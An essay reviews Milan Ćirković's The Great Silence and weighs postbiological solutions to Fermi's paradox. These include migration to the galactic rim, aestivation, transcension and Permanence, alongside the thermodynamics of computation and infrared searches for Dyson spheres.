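# Milan Ćirković's The Great Silence and postbiological answers to Fermi's paradox

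## The paradox as Ćirković states it, and how he sorts the answers

Fermi's paradox is the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his companions where everybody was at a lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, after some talk of flying saucers. The Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published a similar puzzle in 1933, and in the 1970s and 1980s Michael Hart and Frank Tipler used the paradox to argue that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Other writers have proposed dozens of solutions. Several of these suppose that old civilizations become postbiological, meaning that their dominant minds are machines, uploads or other products of technology rather than natural selection. They also suppose that such minds would live in ways we would not notice.

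*The Great Silence* (Oxford University Press, 2018), by the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, tries to sort all these answers. In *Velika tišina*, the book's Serbian edition, Ćirković (2020) says he is optimistic that intelligent beings exist elsewhere in our galaxy. He compares this to seeing rain through the window and taking an umbrella for the whole trip across town, because weather usually extends beyond one street. Life and intelligence on an ordinary planet should likewise be a local sample of a wider process. He is agnostic about whether we could communicate with such beings, and thinks the sceptics have much the better arguments on that question. The others may be extinct, unwilling to talk, or so different in mind that no meaningful exchange could take place.

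### The arithmetic

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. A species travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need 100,000 / 0.01 = 10 million years to cross it. The galaxy is roughly a thousand times older than that, so if one species failed to spread, another had time to try.

Settling a galaxy takes longer than crossing it because settlers have to stop and build new ships. Ćirković (2009) allows for this in *Fermi's Paradox*, a review article that contains much of the book's scheme in an earlier form. He gives a range of one million to 100 million years, which he calls the Fermi–Hart timescale. The short end corresponds to Tipler's scenario, in which self-replicating probes build copies from the raw materials of each planetary system they reach. The long end is only about a forty-fifth of the Earth's age of 4.46 billion years.

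In Fermi's day nobody knew how old other planets were, so one could reasonably suppose that the Earth was among the oldest and that humans had arrived first. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver made this much less plausible in 2001, when he estimated the ages of Earth-like planets across the galaxy. Ćirković reports that such planets began to form more than 9 billion years ago and that their median age is 6.4 ± 0.7 billion years, which makes the typical one 1.9 ± 0.7 billion years older than ours. This difference is 19 times the longest settlement time in the Fermi–Hart range, or 12 times at the bottom of the error bar.

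These planet ages don't show how many planets produce anyone who could build a ship. To infer old civilizations from old planets, one has to assume that what happened here happens elsewhere at about the same pace. In the review *Milan M. Ćirković*, Wright (2018), an astronomer who works on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), also complains that the book presents Lineweaver's work without much indication of how widely the field accepts it. But the margin is large enough that a modest correction to the planet ages would not resolve the paradox.

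### Three versions, and why the strong one survives

Ćirković thinks much of the confusion about Fermi's paradox comes from people arguing about different problems under one name. He therefore separates three versions, which Costa-Leite (2022) summarises in *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses*. ProtoFP is more or less Fermi's own question. There are no extraterrestrials on Earth, which is hard to reconcile with what we suppose they could do. WeakFP extends the absence to the whole Solar System. StrongFP extends it to our entire past light cone, that is, to every place and moment from which light has had time to reach us. We find no intentional activity, manifestation or trace of another civilization anywhere in that region, and Ćirković holds that this is incompatible with the existence of many civilizations with the capacities we usually assume.

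If starships are impossible, nobody could have come here, which answers ProtoFP and WeakFP. StrongFP is harder to answer, because a civilization can stay at home and still be visible from far away.

The standard example is the Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures that captures most of a star's light. The captured energy has to leave again as waste heat, so a distant astronomer would see an object that is faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Building one requires no interstellar travel. Its builders would be a Type II civilization on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced in 1964. The scale ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Humans have not reached Type I, but our radio signals and city lights are already spreading outward at the speed of light.

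Ćirković defended the move to StrongFP against Robert Gray, who argued in 2015 that Fermi had doubted only the feasibility of interstellar travel and that the so-called paradox was neither Fermi's nor a paradox. In *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), Ćirković replies that the history of a problem's name has no bearing on the problem itself. Astronomers still study planetary nebulae, for example, even though the nebulae have nothing to do with planets. He also argues that physical visits are a special case of a general question about detectability, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse.

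This seems right, except that if travel between stars were impossible, it would explain why we see no Type III civilizations, since nobody could reach the other stars to use them. Ćirković counts the failure to find any, after surveys of a huge volume of space, among the facts that make the paradox worse. The impossibility of travel would still not explain the absence of Type II civilizations, beacons and all other visible engineering.

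Even finding one alien civilization would not resolve StrongFP, which surprised some of the book's reviewers. Wright points to Ćirković's comparison with Olbers' paradox, the puzzle of why the night sky is dark if the universe holds stars in every direction. Spotting a single star does not solve that puzzle, and finding one civilization would likewise not explain why the sky is not full of them.

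Costa-Leite puts the strong version into propositional logic. Let p stand for "extraterrestrial intelligences exist" and q for "they are detectable". Then three sentences that each look reasonable,

p → q, p, ¬q,

together yield both q and ¬q. Costa-Leite thinks that only two things could dissolve the contradiction. One is a proof that p is false, which nobody could obtain without searching the whole universe, and the other is an actual detection. A story about why the aliens are hard to see would, on this view, explain the silence without solving the paradox.

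That is too strict. A hypothesis on which old civilizations leave nothing for us to see denies p → q, which removes the contradiction just as denying p does. Most postbiological answers work this way. Costa-Leite also moves rather quickly from "not detected" to "not detectable". If astronomers have barely begun to look, something could be detectable and still undetected.

### What the paradox assumes

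Ćirković writes the argument as a sum: the size and age of the galaxy, plus the absence of detections, plus some additional assumptions, lead to the paradoxical conclusion. Without the additional assumptions, there is no contradiction. The book's philosophical work is to spell those assumptions out.

Realism, the working assumption of nearly all science, is the view that a material world exists and that we perceive it more or less correctly. It implies that if we observe no traces of extraterrestrials, there really are none in view. The accompanying assumption, naturalism, is that life and intelligence arise from natural processes wherever conditions permit.

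Copernicanism is the assumption that the Earth and humanity are typical in place, time and kind. Typical does not mean random, since, as Ćirković notes, a point picked at random would almost certainly lie in the empty space between galaxies, where there are no observers.

Gradualism holds that the processes shaping life run at roughly steady rates, without decisive large-scale catastrophes, so the present is a guide to the past. Charles Lyell brought it into geology in the nineteenth century. Ćirković clearly regards it as the easiest assumption to give up, since geologists have been giving it up anyway, especially after the discovery in 1980 that an impact from space helped kill off the dinosaurs.

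Non-exclusivity is the requirement that an answer hold for practically all civilizations, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. It comes from a 1983 review by the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin. Nuclear war, for example, would explain the silence only if practically all civilizations destroyed themselves that way, on planets with no contact and no common history. That would require a great many separate causes that happen to have the same effect. A gamma-ray burst (a brief and enormously energetic explosion) that caused mass extinctions across a large part of the galaxy would meet the requirement better, since one cause would cover many planets.

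The most popular reply to Fermi's question, and the one people tend to give when they first hear about the paradox, is that perhaps the aliens just don't want to talk to us. Ćirković calls this the Hermit Hypothesis and discusses it at some length in a part of the book that a blog reposted as *Fermi's Paradox* (2024). The hypothesis fails because it assumes too much. It requires every civilization, whatever its evolutionary origins, to have a single will that it can enforce on all its members for as long as it lasts. Yet technology, at least in human history, has tended to give more power to individuals and small groups. Staying silent would also take sustained effort. A technological society changes its surroundings whether it means to or not, so a hermit civilization would have to keep suppressing the ordinary by-products of its industry over very long periods.

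### Four families of answers

Ćirković obtains his families by giving up one assumption and keeping the others.

Ćirković calls answers that give up realism solipsist. They hold that extraterrestrials are here, or have been, and that our observations mislead us. In the science-fiction writer Stephen Baxter's Planetarium Hypothesis, for example, an advanced civilization has built an illusion around us, and the empty sky that astronomers study is part of it. Ćirković calls such ideas a counsel of despair and includes them mostly for logical completeness, because hardly any observation could count against them.

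If we drop Copernicanism, we get the rare-Earth family of answers, named after Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's 2000 book *Rare Earth*. They argued that microbes are probably common and complex life extremely rare. A planet like ours needs, among other things, a large moon to steady its axis, a giant planet at the right distance to deflect comets, and enough radioactive material inside to keep its plates moving. Each condition is unlikely, and the combination may have occurred only once in the Milky Way.

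Neocatastrophic answers drop gradualism. James Annis proposed in 1999 that gamma-ray bursts have repeatedly reset evolution over much of the galaxy. If so, only the time since the last reset counts, and other planets lose the head start of almost two billion years implied by Lineweaver's figures, so nobody is much older than we are. Ćirković likes this family of answers partly because an answer like Annis's needs one kind of cause and leaves the Earth as ordinary as before.

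The logistic family is more loosely defined. The 2009 article has only a short section of "other solutions" that fit nowhere else. In the book these become a family of their own, which CERN Courier's review *The Great Silence* (2018) traces to possible universal physical, economic or metabolic limits. These answers drop the expectation that a civilization with enough time will spread, or build, on a scale we would notice. The Persistence hypothesis belongs here. Geoffrey Landis and Osame Kinouchi showed with models of interstellar colonization that, under certain conditions, settlers leave large bubbles of space untouched, and we may live inside one. That would explain the lack of visitors well enough, but it does much less to explain StrongFP, because someone inside an empty bubble should still be able to see signs of civilizations outside it.

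Answers in any of these groups can violate non-exclusivity. The Zoo Hypothesis, on which older civilizations have agreed to leave us undisturbed, gives up realism and also violates non-exclusivity, because it needs a uniform policy across the galaxy.

### The tournament

In chapter 8, "The Tournament", Ćirković grades 36 hypotheses from A to F. Broderick's (2019) review, also titled *The Great Silence*, lists them all: 13 solipsist, 5 rare-Earth, 10 neocatastrophic and 8 logistic. Nine receive an F. Only the "Gaian Window", a rare-Earth hypothesis, receives the highest grade given, an A-minus.

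According to this hypothesis, only a few Earth-like planets develop a stable biotic feedback, in which living things help keep their planet fit for life. The star brightens, the atmosphere changes, and the crust and interior evolve. On most worlds, one of these changes wipes out life before life can stabilize conditions. Earth is one of the very few planets where life survived a series of near-lethal bottlenecks.

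This winner is surprising because Ćirković leans towards the view that the galaxy contains other minds, and Wright came away from the book with the impression that rare-Earth solutions had lost nearly all credibility for him. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since "a few planets" leaves room for others. CERN Courier describes the marks as ratings of how fully each hypothesis would solve the paradox, and an idea can do that well and still be improbable. Broderick still finds the grades "rather subjective", and it is hard to disagree. Wright adds that the answers many SETI researchers would favour are not among those graded, including the suggestion that the galaxy is not silent and we are just not listening.

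Ćirković sorts answers by the assumption they give up rather than the kind of mind they describe, so the postbiological answers fall into different categories. He places the idea that civilizations move to the cold rim of the galaxy under logistics. He counts the idea that they turn into something unrecognizable as neocatastrophic, since the change is supposed to be sudden.

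## Machine civilizations that move to the cold or wait for it

If old civilizations turn into machines, what we should expect to see depends on what those machines want. The historian of science Steven Dick proposed an answer in 2003, which he called the Intelligence Principle. He held that the central force in cultural evolution is the effort to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

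In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury base a solution to Fermi's paradox on this principle. Natural selection gave living things a drive to hold territory and fill whatever space they can reach. Ćirković and Bradbury argue that such drives lose relevance once evolution becomes postbiological, because change then comes from deliberate design rather than from competition between organisms. If civilizations lose the drive to expand, we have less reason to expect a galactic empire.

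This conclusion seems premature. A mind that wants to think more can use more matter and energy, whatever drives its makers passed on to it, so the urge to expand may return as a means to more thinking.

### The price of a bit

The rest of their argument is physics. A bit of memory has two possible states, and erasing it means forcing it into one of them, whatever it held before. This lowers the entropy of the memory by k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least k_B T ln 2, which is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. An energy budget ΔE therefore pays for at most

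I_max = ΔE / (k_B T ln 2)

bits. Ćirković and Bradbury call this bound the Brillouin inequality. With energy in ergs and temperature in kelvins, it comes to 1.05 × 10^16 × ΔE/T.

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, a computer can process about 3.5 × 10^13 bits with one erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule). The coldest natural surroundings are those of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 K. There the computer can process about 3.8 × 10^15 bits with the same energy, or 110 times as many.

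The limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then retracing its steps. But even such a computer has to correct errors and prepare blank memory, so it still uses some energy for erasure.

### Moving to the rim

The temperature of a solid object floating between the stars depends mainly on starlight. For a dust grain in our part of the galaxy, starlight provides about a million times as much heat as collisions with gas. Far outside the disk, the galaxy acts as a single light source whose intensity falls as 1/R², where R is the distance from the galactic centre. The object radiates heat in proportion to T⁴, where T is its temperature. At equilibrium, T ∝ 1/√R, so the amount of computation possible per unit of energy rises as √R.

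Under the migration hypothesis, which appears in *The Great Silence* as "Living on the Rim", advanced civilizations drift outward to the cold edge of the galaxy, away from the places where we look for them. Ćirković and Bradbury add that the outer galaxy has fewer supernovae and that its gas contains more of the original hydrogen. Stars burn hydrogen wastefully, so a careful civilization would rather fuse it under its own control.

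Doubling the distance improves efficiency by only about 41% (a factor of √2), and even this is an overestimate because the √R rule ignores the microwave background. Ćirković and Bradbury put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at 7 × 10^-13 ergs per cubic centimetre and that of the background at 4 × 10^-13. A perfectly black, unpowered object exposed to both would settle at about 3.5 K. Moving it out of the galaxy would cool it to 2.7 K and raise its efficiency by less than 30%. Nearly all of the factor of 110 comes from moving away from the home star, which a civilization can do almost anywhere. Real materials may run warmer than this ideal object, as dust grains do, so moving to the rim could help some designs more.

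The density of matter in the disk falls exponentially with distance from the centre, by a factor of e every 3 kiloparsecs (about 10,000 light years). Between 20 and 40 kiloparsecs it drops by a factor of nearly 800, while the gain from moving is 41% at best. This limits how far out the migration would go, although the limit would be farther out if the migrants could use dark matter, which thins more slowly.

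Ćirković and Bradbury argue that the move would still save more energy than it uses. The migrants could travel slowly as stored information, using little energy except to speed up and slow down. The savings would accumulate for as long as the civilization lasts. Ćirković and Bradbury think these savings would make up for the energy used in the move in a time that is short compared with the lives of stars, or even with the journey itself. They say the calculation is not difficult, but they don't show it. Their claim is plausible for a civilization that plans to run for billions of years and has enough fuel at its destination.

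I think the more serious difficulty is that a working computer makes its own heat.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, gives the temperature of a shell that captures all of a star's light as T = T_s √(R_s/r), where T_s and R_s are the star's temperature and radius and r is the shell's radius. Around the Sun, a shell at the Earth's distance would be about 390 K. To cool to 10 K, it would have to be about 1,500 times as wide, and whether the surrounding sky was at 3.5 K or 2.7 K would make almost no difference.

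Wright finds that a shell's rate of computing grows only as the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the material adds about 19%. A builder with limited material does best to put it close to the star and run it hot. Moving to the rim would therefore help only machines that use very little power for their size.

### City-states and the eighth assumption

Ćirković and Bradbury expect the migrants to be small, compact and efficient, and compare them to city-states rather than colonial empires. They argue that city-states, from ancient Greece and Babylonia to medieval Italy, have a longer and stronger tradition than the two dozen or so empires in history, which fell partly because they ignored the limits of resources and communication. There is also a physical reason to stay compact, since a mind spread over many light years would have to wait years for signals from its own parts.

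They admit that any analogy with human history is doubtful. This one also supports their argument less than it might seem to. Greek city-states existed alongside the Persian Empire, and a galaxy with a thousand quiet city-states and one empire would not look silent. Non-exclusivity is meant to test for this problem.

The hypothesis rests on eight assumptions. Most concern physics and astronomy, or are cautious guesses about technology, such as that interstellar travel will always be slow and expensive. The eighth is that advanced civilizations will tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing, however different their biology and culture. Ćirković and Bradbury call it the most controversial, since it is a claim about what such beings value. They argue that civilizations at two extremes, one devoted to pleasure and the other to the greatest accomplishments it can manage,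 would both want as much computing capacity and efficiency as possible.

According to the formula for I_max, a civilization can compute more by lowering T, which improves efficiency, or by raising ΔE, which adds capacity. Moving into the cold gains a factor of about a hundred at most, while taking over the other stars of the galaxy would multiply the energy supply by tens of billions. A civilization that wanted the most computing would do both, and we ought to see its expansion to other stars.

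### Sleeping until the universe cools

Ćirković later co-wrote a paper that accepts this point. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. It proposes that early civilizations therefore spread over a large region, secure its matter and then aestivate, which means to sleep through a hot summer. The summer here is the present age of the universe. *The Great Silence* calls the idea "Great Old Ones".

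The same formula gives machine civilizations a reason to wait for the cold rather than travel to it. As the universe expands, the background radiation cools exponentially. In about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a minimum of 2.67 × 10^-30 K, set by the faint radiation of the cosmic horizon. Each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. The mass-energy of the Earth, used late enough, would therefore allow more computing than that of the entire observable universe used now.

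In practice the gain would be smaller. At the floor temperature, a civilization the size of a galaxy supercluster would take 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic machine would run at about 10^-8 K, which the background reaches in about 270 billion years. If the argument is sound, that is still a good reason to wait, because each joule could then erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can now.

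A sleeping civilization could lose its resources to someone who is awake. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suppose that the sleepers leave automatic systems on guard, with enough backup copies to survive the wait. These would stop invaders, young civilizations and impatient members of the sleepers' own society from using up the resources, perhaps by banning self-replicating probes.

With such guards, the hypothesis could meet non-exclusivity, because civilizations would not all have to choose silence if the oldest could enforce it. But the hypothesis would also require the sleepers to resolve their internal disagreements before they sleep, hold their borders against equals, and do all this without our noticing. They would eventually have to deal with us too, either by capping our technology or by bringing us into their system.

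They must also decide which natural losses are worth preventing. Starlight is a minor one, since a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, and sleepers who can convert mass into energy could let the stars burn. Collisions between galaxies can eject much more mass, but steering a galaxy out of the way over a billion years would give off as much light as 500 trillion Suns. Astronomers see nothing like this, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers near us either care only about local resources or place little value on keeping distant matter within reach.

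### Does waiting gain anything?

Bennett, known for his work on reversible computing, the economist Robin Hanson, and Riedel reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the thermodynamic argument is wrong. They say the scarce resource is negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum entropy, rather than energy. One bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky.

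For example, two equal blocks of matter might start at 400 K and 100 K. An ideal heat engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the entropy from those bits into the cooler block, until both blocks reach 250 K. If each block has heat capacity C, their combined entropy rises by C ln(250²/(400 × 100)), or about 0.45 C. This is enough to erase about 0.64 C/k_B bits, whatever the background temperature.

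Sandberg and colleagues get a different answer because they assume, in effect, that a civilization can put its entropy only into the background radiation. The present universe is full of matter far from equilibrium that could absorb it instead. Waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. Until then, Bennett and colleagues argue, it has every reason to be active and to seize as much of the universe as possible. If they are right, the physics that Sandberg and colleagues used to explain the silence makes it harder to explain.

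One objection to Bennett and colleagues is that entropy stored in a warm reservoir today takes up room that would be worth more later. They answer that an ideal transfer is reversible, so the civilization can move the entropy somewhere colder in the future and lose nothing. Real machines leak, though, and their model leaves out the practical limits of insulation. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarized his argument fairly, which does not mean he accepted the criticism, and no formal rejoinder seems to have followed. Their reply defeats the claim that thermodynamics alone makes it rational to sleep now, but a civilization might still have some other reason to wait.

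Bennett and colleagues do not discuss migration, but their reply seems to apply to it in part, because Ćirković and Bradbury also treat energy as the scarce resource and the surroundings as the place to put waste heat. If the scarce resource is negentropy instead, a machine with hot and cold matter at hand could erase as many bits near the Sun as at the galaxy's rim. It could also run cold anywhere, because an ideal refrigerator does not destroy negentropy, and the machine could recover the negentropy it used for cooling when it warmed up again.

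The reply has less force against a machine that runs on starlight and radiates its heat into space as it computes. Such a machine does get more computing from each joule if its radiator is colder, but it can cool the radiator by making it larger, without moving across the galaxy.

### Looking for the waste heat

Any large computer gives off waste heat, as a Dyson sphere does, so astronomers can look for heavy energy use without knowing its purpose.

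The largest users would be Type III civilizations. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016) describes a survey, Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology, that used infrared data from NASA's WISE satellite on about 100,000 galaxies. The survey found no galaxy in which Dyson spheres had converted 85% or more of the starlight into heat, and it set weaker limits on galaxies with partial coverage.

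Lacki then considered a much colder possibility, a galaxy wrapped in artificial dust only slightly warmer than the microwave background. It would be invisible to WISE but bright in microwaves. He checked the Planck satellite's catalogue of compact sources and found none with the right spectrum, which rules out such galaxies among about 3 million. Low temperature alone therefore would not hide a civilization that uses a galaxy's worth of power, because it has to give off that energy as heat at some wavelength.

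These results fit the prediction that advanced civilizations live as city-states, and they fit an empty universe equally well.

The most recent results for individual stars come from Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues picked out seven Dyson sphere candidates from about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, dim red stars, and all were brighter in the infrared than expected. The excess matched partial Dyson spheres at 100 to 275 K that captured about 7 to 17% of the star's light. In *Project Hephaistos – III*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined these stars and three similar ones. The stars looked like ordinary M dwarfs, without the signs of youth that usually accompany a warm disk of dust.

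The heat seems to come from galaxies behind the stars. WISE blurs together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a dusty background galaxy can make a star look too warm. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*, suggested that such galaxies might account for all seven candidates. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, report that the source near candidate G is the active core of a distant galaxy. In archival images of the other nine stars, they found clear contamination in B and C, weaker hints in A, H and J, and no obvious sign in D, E, F and I.

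James Webb Space Telescope observations have since settled the question for two of those four stars, D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – IV*, found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each, and no evidence of excess heat from the stars themselves. The archival images had shown no clear sign of either galaxy, so the lack of obvious contamination in F and I is weak evidence that anything unusual surrounds those stars.

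Compact, cool machines would escape nearly all of these searches. An object at 10 K radiates mostly at wavelengths around 0.3 millimetres, far beyond the 22-micrometre limit of WISE. The Hephaistos candidates all lie within 1,000 light years, while the galactic rim is more than 20,000 light years away. A machine that took a star's entire output would still dim the star and give off the same power as heat, but one that used far less might have no effect we could measure. Sandberg and colleagues describe a realistic machine that would run on about 10^10 watts even when active, roughly the output of a large power station.

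Ćirković and Bradbury suggest looking for engineering at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, where migrants should gather. Finding it would be strong evidence for their hypothesis, but failing to find it would be much weaker evidence against it, because the city-states they envision could be too faint to see at that distance.

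## Advanced minds that become unrecognizable, lose intelligence or destroy others

A civilization at the galaxy's rim, or one asleep under guard, would still consist of machines that a good enough telescope could find. In other postbiological answers, there is less to find. Old minds may become something we would not recognize as a civilization, they may lose their intelligence, or machines may kill them.

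### Minds that leave the visible world

Tsiolkovsky posed his version of the paradox in 1933 and offered an answer. Influenced by his teacher Nikolai Fedorov and other Russian cosmists, he concluded that civilizations much older than ours have evolved into a "superreason" with almost godlike powers and with interests we cannot imagine. Ćirković, who recounts this in *Fermi's Paradox*, calls the idea the Transcendence hypothesis. Modern versions usually appeal to a technological singularity, the point when self-improving machines change the world faster than humans can follow.

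In this general form, the hypothesis is too vague to explain much. A mind with unimaginable interests might want to rearrange the stars, which we would notice. To explain the silence, one has to say how the change affects a civilization's use of matter and energy, and why practically every civilization goes through it. Ćirković concedes that nobody can estimate how closely such changes would be linked across civilizations while the singularity remains a mystery.

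According to the futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis, advanced civilizations grow inward rather than outward because their technology needs less and less space, time, energy and matter for each step of computing. They would eventually become something like a black hole. A mind that compact has the advantage of not having to wait years for signals from its own parts. It could also be very hard to see, since a black hole with the mass of the Earth is less than two centimetres across.

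A dense computer may still be detectable, though, because it has to get rid of its heat. If it shrinks to a hundredth of its radius and uses as much power as before, it has to run ten times as hot. To disappear, it would have to use little power or operate inside a black hole, and nobody knows how a computer could work inside one.

Another difficulty is that a civilization can compute inward and still send something outward. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a civilization living in one place has good reason to keep backups near other stars. Let p be the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would end such a civilization, V the value it places on its survival, and c the cost of the backups. Backups are worthwhile if

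pV > c.

Launching a probe seems to take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. A civilization would refuse to use this energy only if it felt safe where it was, cared little about surviving, or always had a better use for it.

Ćirković had already partly replied in *Against the Empire* (2008), where he repeats that postbiological minds lose the biological drive to spread. He thinks this also weakens, "in a more subtle way", the argument that civilizations expand because the universe can still destroy them. But this reply doesn't easily get around Ivliev's inequality, which requires only that a mind wants to continue, for whatever reason. A better reply might be that backups are dangerous too, because a copy left alone for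 a million years could come back as a rival. Ivliev's formula leaves out that risk.

Ivliev expects the backups to be small, mostly dormant and hard to see. He takes the lack of any known alien probe as a sign that no old civilization with self-sustaining machine industry arose within reach of us. This conclusion is too strong because, as Ivliev himself says, searches for alien objects in the Solar System are underdeveloped, and an inactive probe on an asteroid could easily have escaped notice.

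Broderick, who reviewed the book, favours transcension over the other answers. He thinks organic and machine people converge "almost inevitably" on a state of connection that may lie beyond spacetime as physics now describes it, though he admits that his novel *Transcension* reflects the same preference. Non-exclusivity requires an answer to apply to nearly every civilization, so his works only if this convergence is almost inevitable, and we have no evidence that every civilization turns inward.

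Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, tries to explain the silence without saying what advanced minds become. Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, supposes that a civilization's technological level K grows exponentially at a rate α. We can detect it only while K lies between a minimum, below which its signals are too weak, and a maximum, above which it uses methods we cannot observe. The time it takes to pass through this window is

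τ = (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min).

Garrett assumes that K_max is a million times K_min, so the window for noticing a civilization lasts about 20 doublings. That is 500 years if technology doubles every 25 years, but only 20 years if it doubles every year, as Garrett thinks it might once machines improve themselves. The assumed ratio matters much less than the doubling time, since even a ratio of 10^15 gives only about 50 doublings.

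Garrett's "transcendence filter" is a reasonable model of how a civilization might stop using radio. Our own broadcasting has already moved from a few powerful transmitters to billions of weak, directional ones. But large structures do not vanish when their builders invent something better. Garrett says that Dyson spheres and similar works are likely to last for millions of years, and he recommends looking for them. His filter can therefore explain why we hear no alien radio, but not why we see no alien engineering, and StrongFP includes both.

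In "New Cosmogony", by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the oldest civilizations are billions of years older than humanity and have spread their information processing through the environment at a very low level. Ćirković includes this idea among the solipsist answers. What we take for the laws of physics is partly these civilizations' activity, so nothing artificial stands out against the natural background. Their long-term plans include changing those laws.

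Probably no observation could count against this idea. The light of distant galaxies fits the physics we measure in laboratories, but a supporter can say that the changes came earlier or happened everywhere at once. The idea also doesn't explain why we see no younger civilizations. If only the very oldest become laws of physics, those one or two billion years ahead of us should still be visible as civilizations. Lem's players would have to prevent them from arising or hide them, and that interference would then explain the silence.

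### Intelligence that does not last

All these answers assume that intelligence keeps growing. In Karl Schroeder's 2002 science-fiction novel *Permanence*, centuries of exploration turn up no technological species similar to humans, because intelligence is a temporary adaptation that species eventually lose as they evolve. Ćirković devoted an essay to the idea, *Permanence* (2005).

The argument starts from adaptationism, the view that natural selection explains most traits of living things. A trait persists while it helps organisms survive and reproduce. When conditions change and the trait no longer helps, it disappears, and the same should be true of intelligence.

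Schroeder gives two reasons why conscious thought would lose its advantage. The less familiar one is that a skill no longer needs thought once a species has mastered it. Our ancestors presumably had to think about throwing rocks, but we now do it by instinct. Over a long enough time, a species might handle physics and engineering the same way, and keep its machines running without being conscious of anything.

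The other reason is that technology is fragile. Humans could drain a swamp and live there, but to stay for millions of years they would need pumps and a society that maintains them, while crocodiles need only swim and eat. After enough wars and system failures, the crocodiles would return. In the novel, a civilization about three billion years old understands this danger and tries to avoid it, but fitter descendants with no use for tools or records replace it on all its worlds.

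If Schroeder is right, most inhabited worlds at any given moment either have not yet developed technology or have lost it. An early start would give a species no lasting lead, because species that evolve faster would also decline sooner. Ćirković cites a related 1987 proposal by the palaeontologist David Raup that animals on other planets might evolve radio communication by natural selection, as some animals on Earth evolved sonar. Their signals could outlast those of any civilization, so a radio search might detect such animals without finding anyone we could talk to.

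Ćirković's main objection is that a civilization can plan against its own decline. It could build what he calls "concentric rings" of safeguards, each taking over when the previous ones fail. Suppose there are three rings that fail independently, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in any century. All three would then fail together about once in 100 million years, and adding rings would make this even rarer. The failures probably wouldn't be fully independent, since one war or one change of beliefs could disable every ring at once. But Schroeder's explanation requires the safeguards to fail nearly everywhere, and there seems to be no reason why they must.

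*Fermi's Paradox* adds that even an extinct civilization should leave engineering behind, and that we have no good reason to think evolution will always work as it has so far. The second point is especially important for postbiological civilizations. Natural selection needs inherited variation, and in *Against the Empire* Ćirković thinks such a civilization is unlikely to keep anything like the genetic lottery of biological reproduction. Minds that copy themselves exactly, or choose their own changes, would not gradually evolve back into less intelligent forms. Permanence therefore works best for civilizations that remain biological, an assumption the other answers in this group give up.

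In the Thoughtfood Exhaustion hypothesis, intelligence ends because nothing is left to think about. The Russian writer Vladimir Khlumov suggested it in a 1987 short story, and the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov developed it a decade later. They held that intelligence exists only in dealing with facts about the world. If a finite amount of information describes the world completely, a civilization will eventually process all of it and have no open questions left, and its intelligence will end. This might happen to a civilization that followed Dick's Intelligence Principle to the end.

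The premise seems wrong, or at least much too strong. Knowing the rules of chess does not tell anyone how every game will go, and a complete theory of physics would likewise leave most of its consequences unexplored. There will also always be more theorems to prove in mathematics. Other civilizations would be another source of new facts, so a mind running short of new facts would have a reason to look for them. And a civilization that had processed all the information in its surroundings would presumably have used a great deal of energy doing so, which we could hope to see.

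Ćirković returned to these themes in *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018). He argues that in a broad range of scenarios, the shift from biology to technology eventually reverses, and postbiological minds reintegrate with the living universe, in a much wider sense of "living" than we use today. Most writers who expect technology to replace biology instead treat uploaded or machine minds as the last stage.

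He compares this to an expanding Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side. Someone who walks along what looks like the outside ends up on what looks like the inside without crossing an edge. In this picture, technology first seems to take a civilization out of nature, but continuing along the same path brings it back. In the end, nobody could tell the products of its culture from the natural environment, so a search for artificial objects would fail even in the right places.

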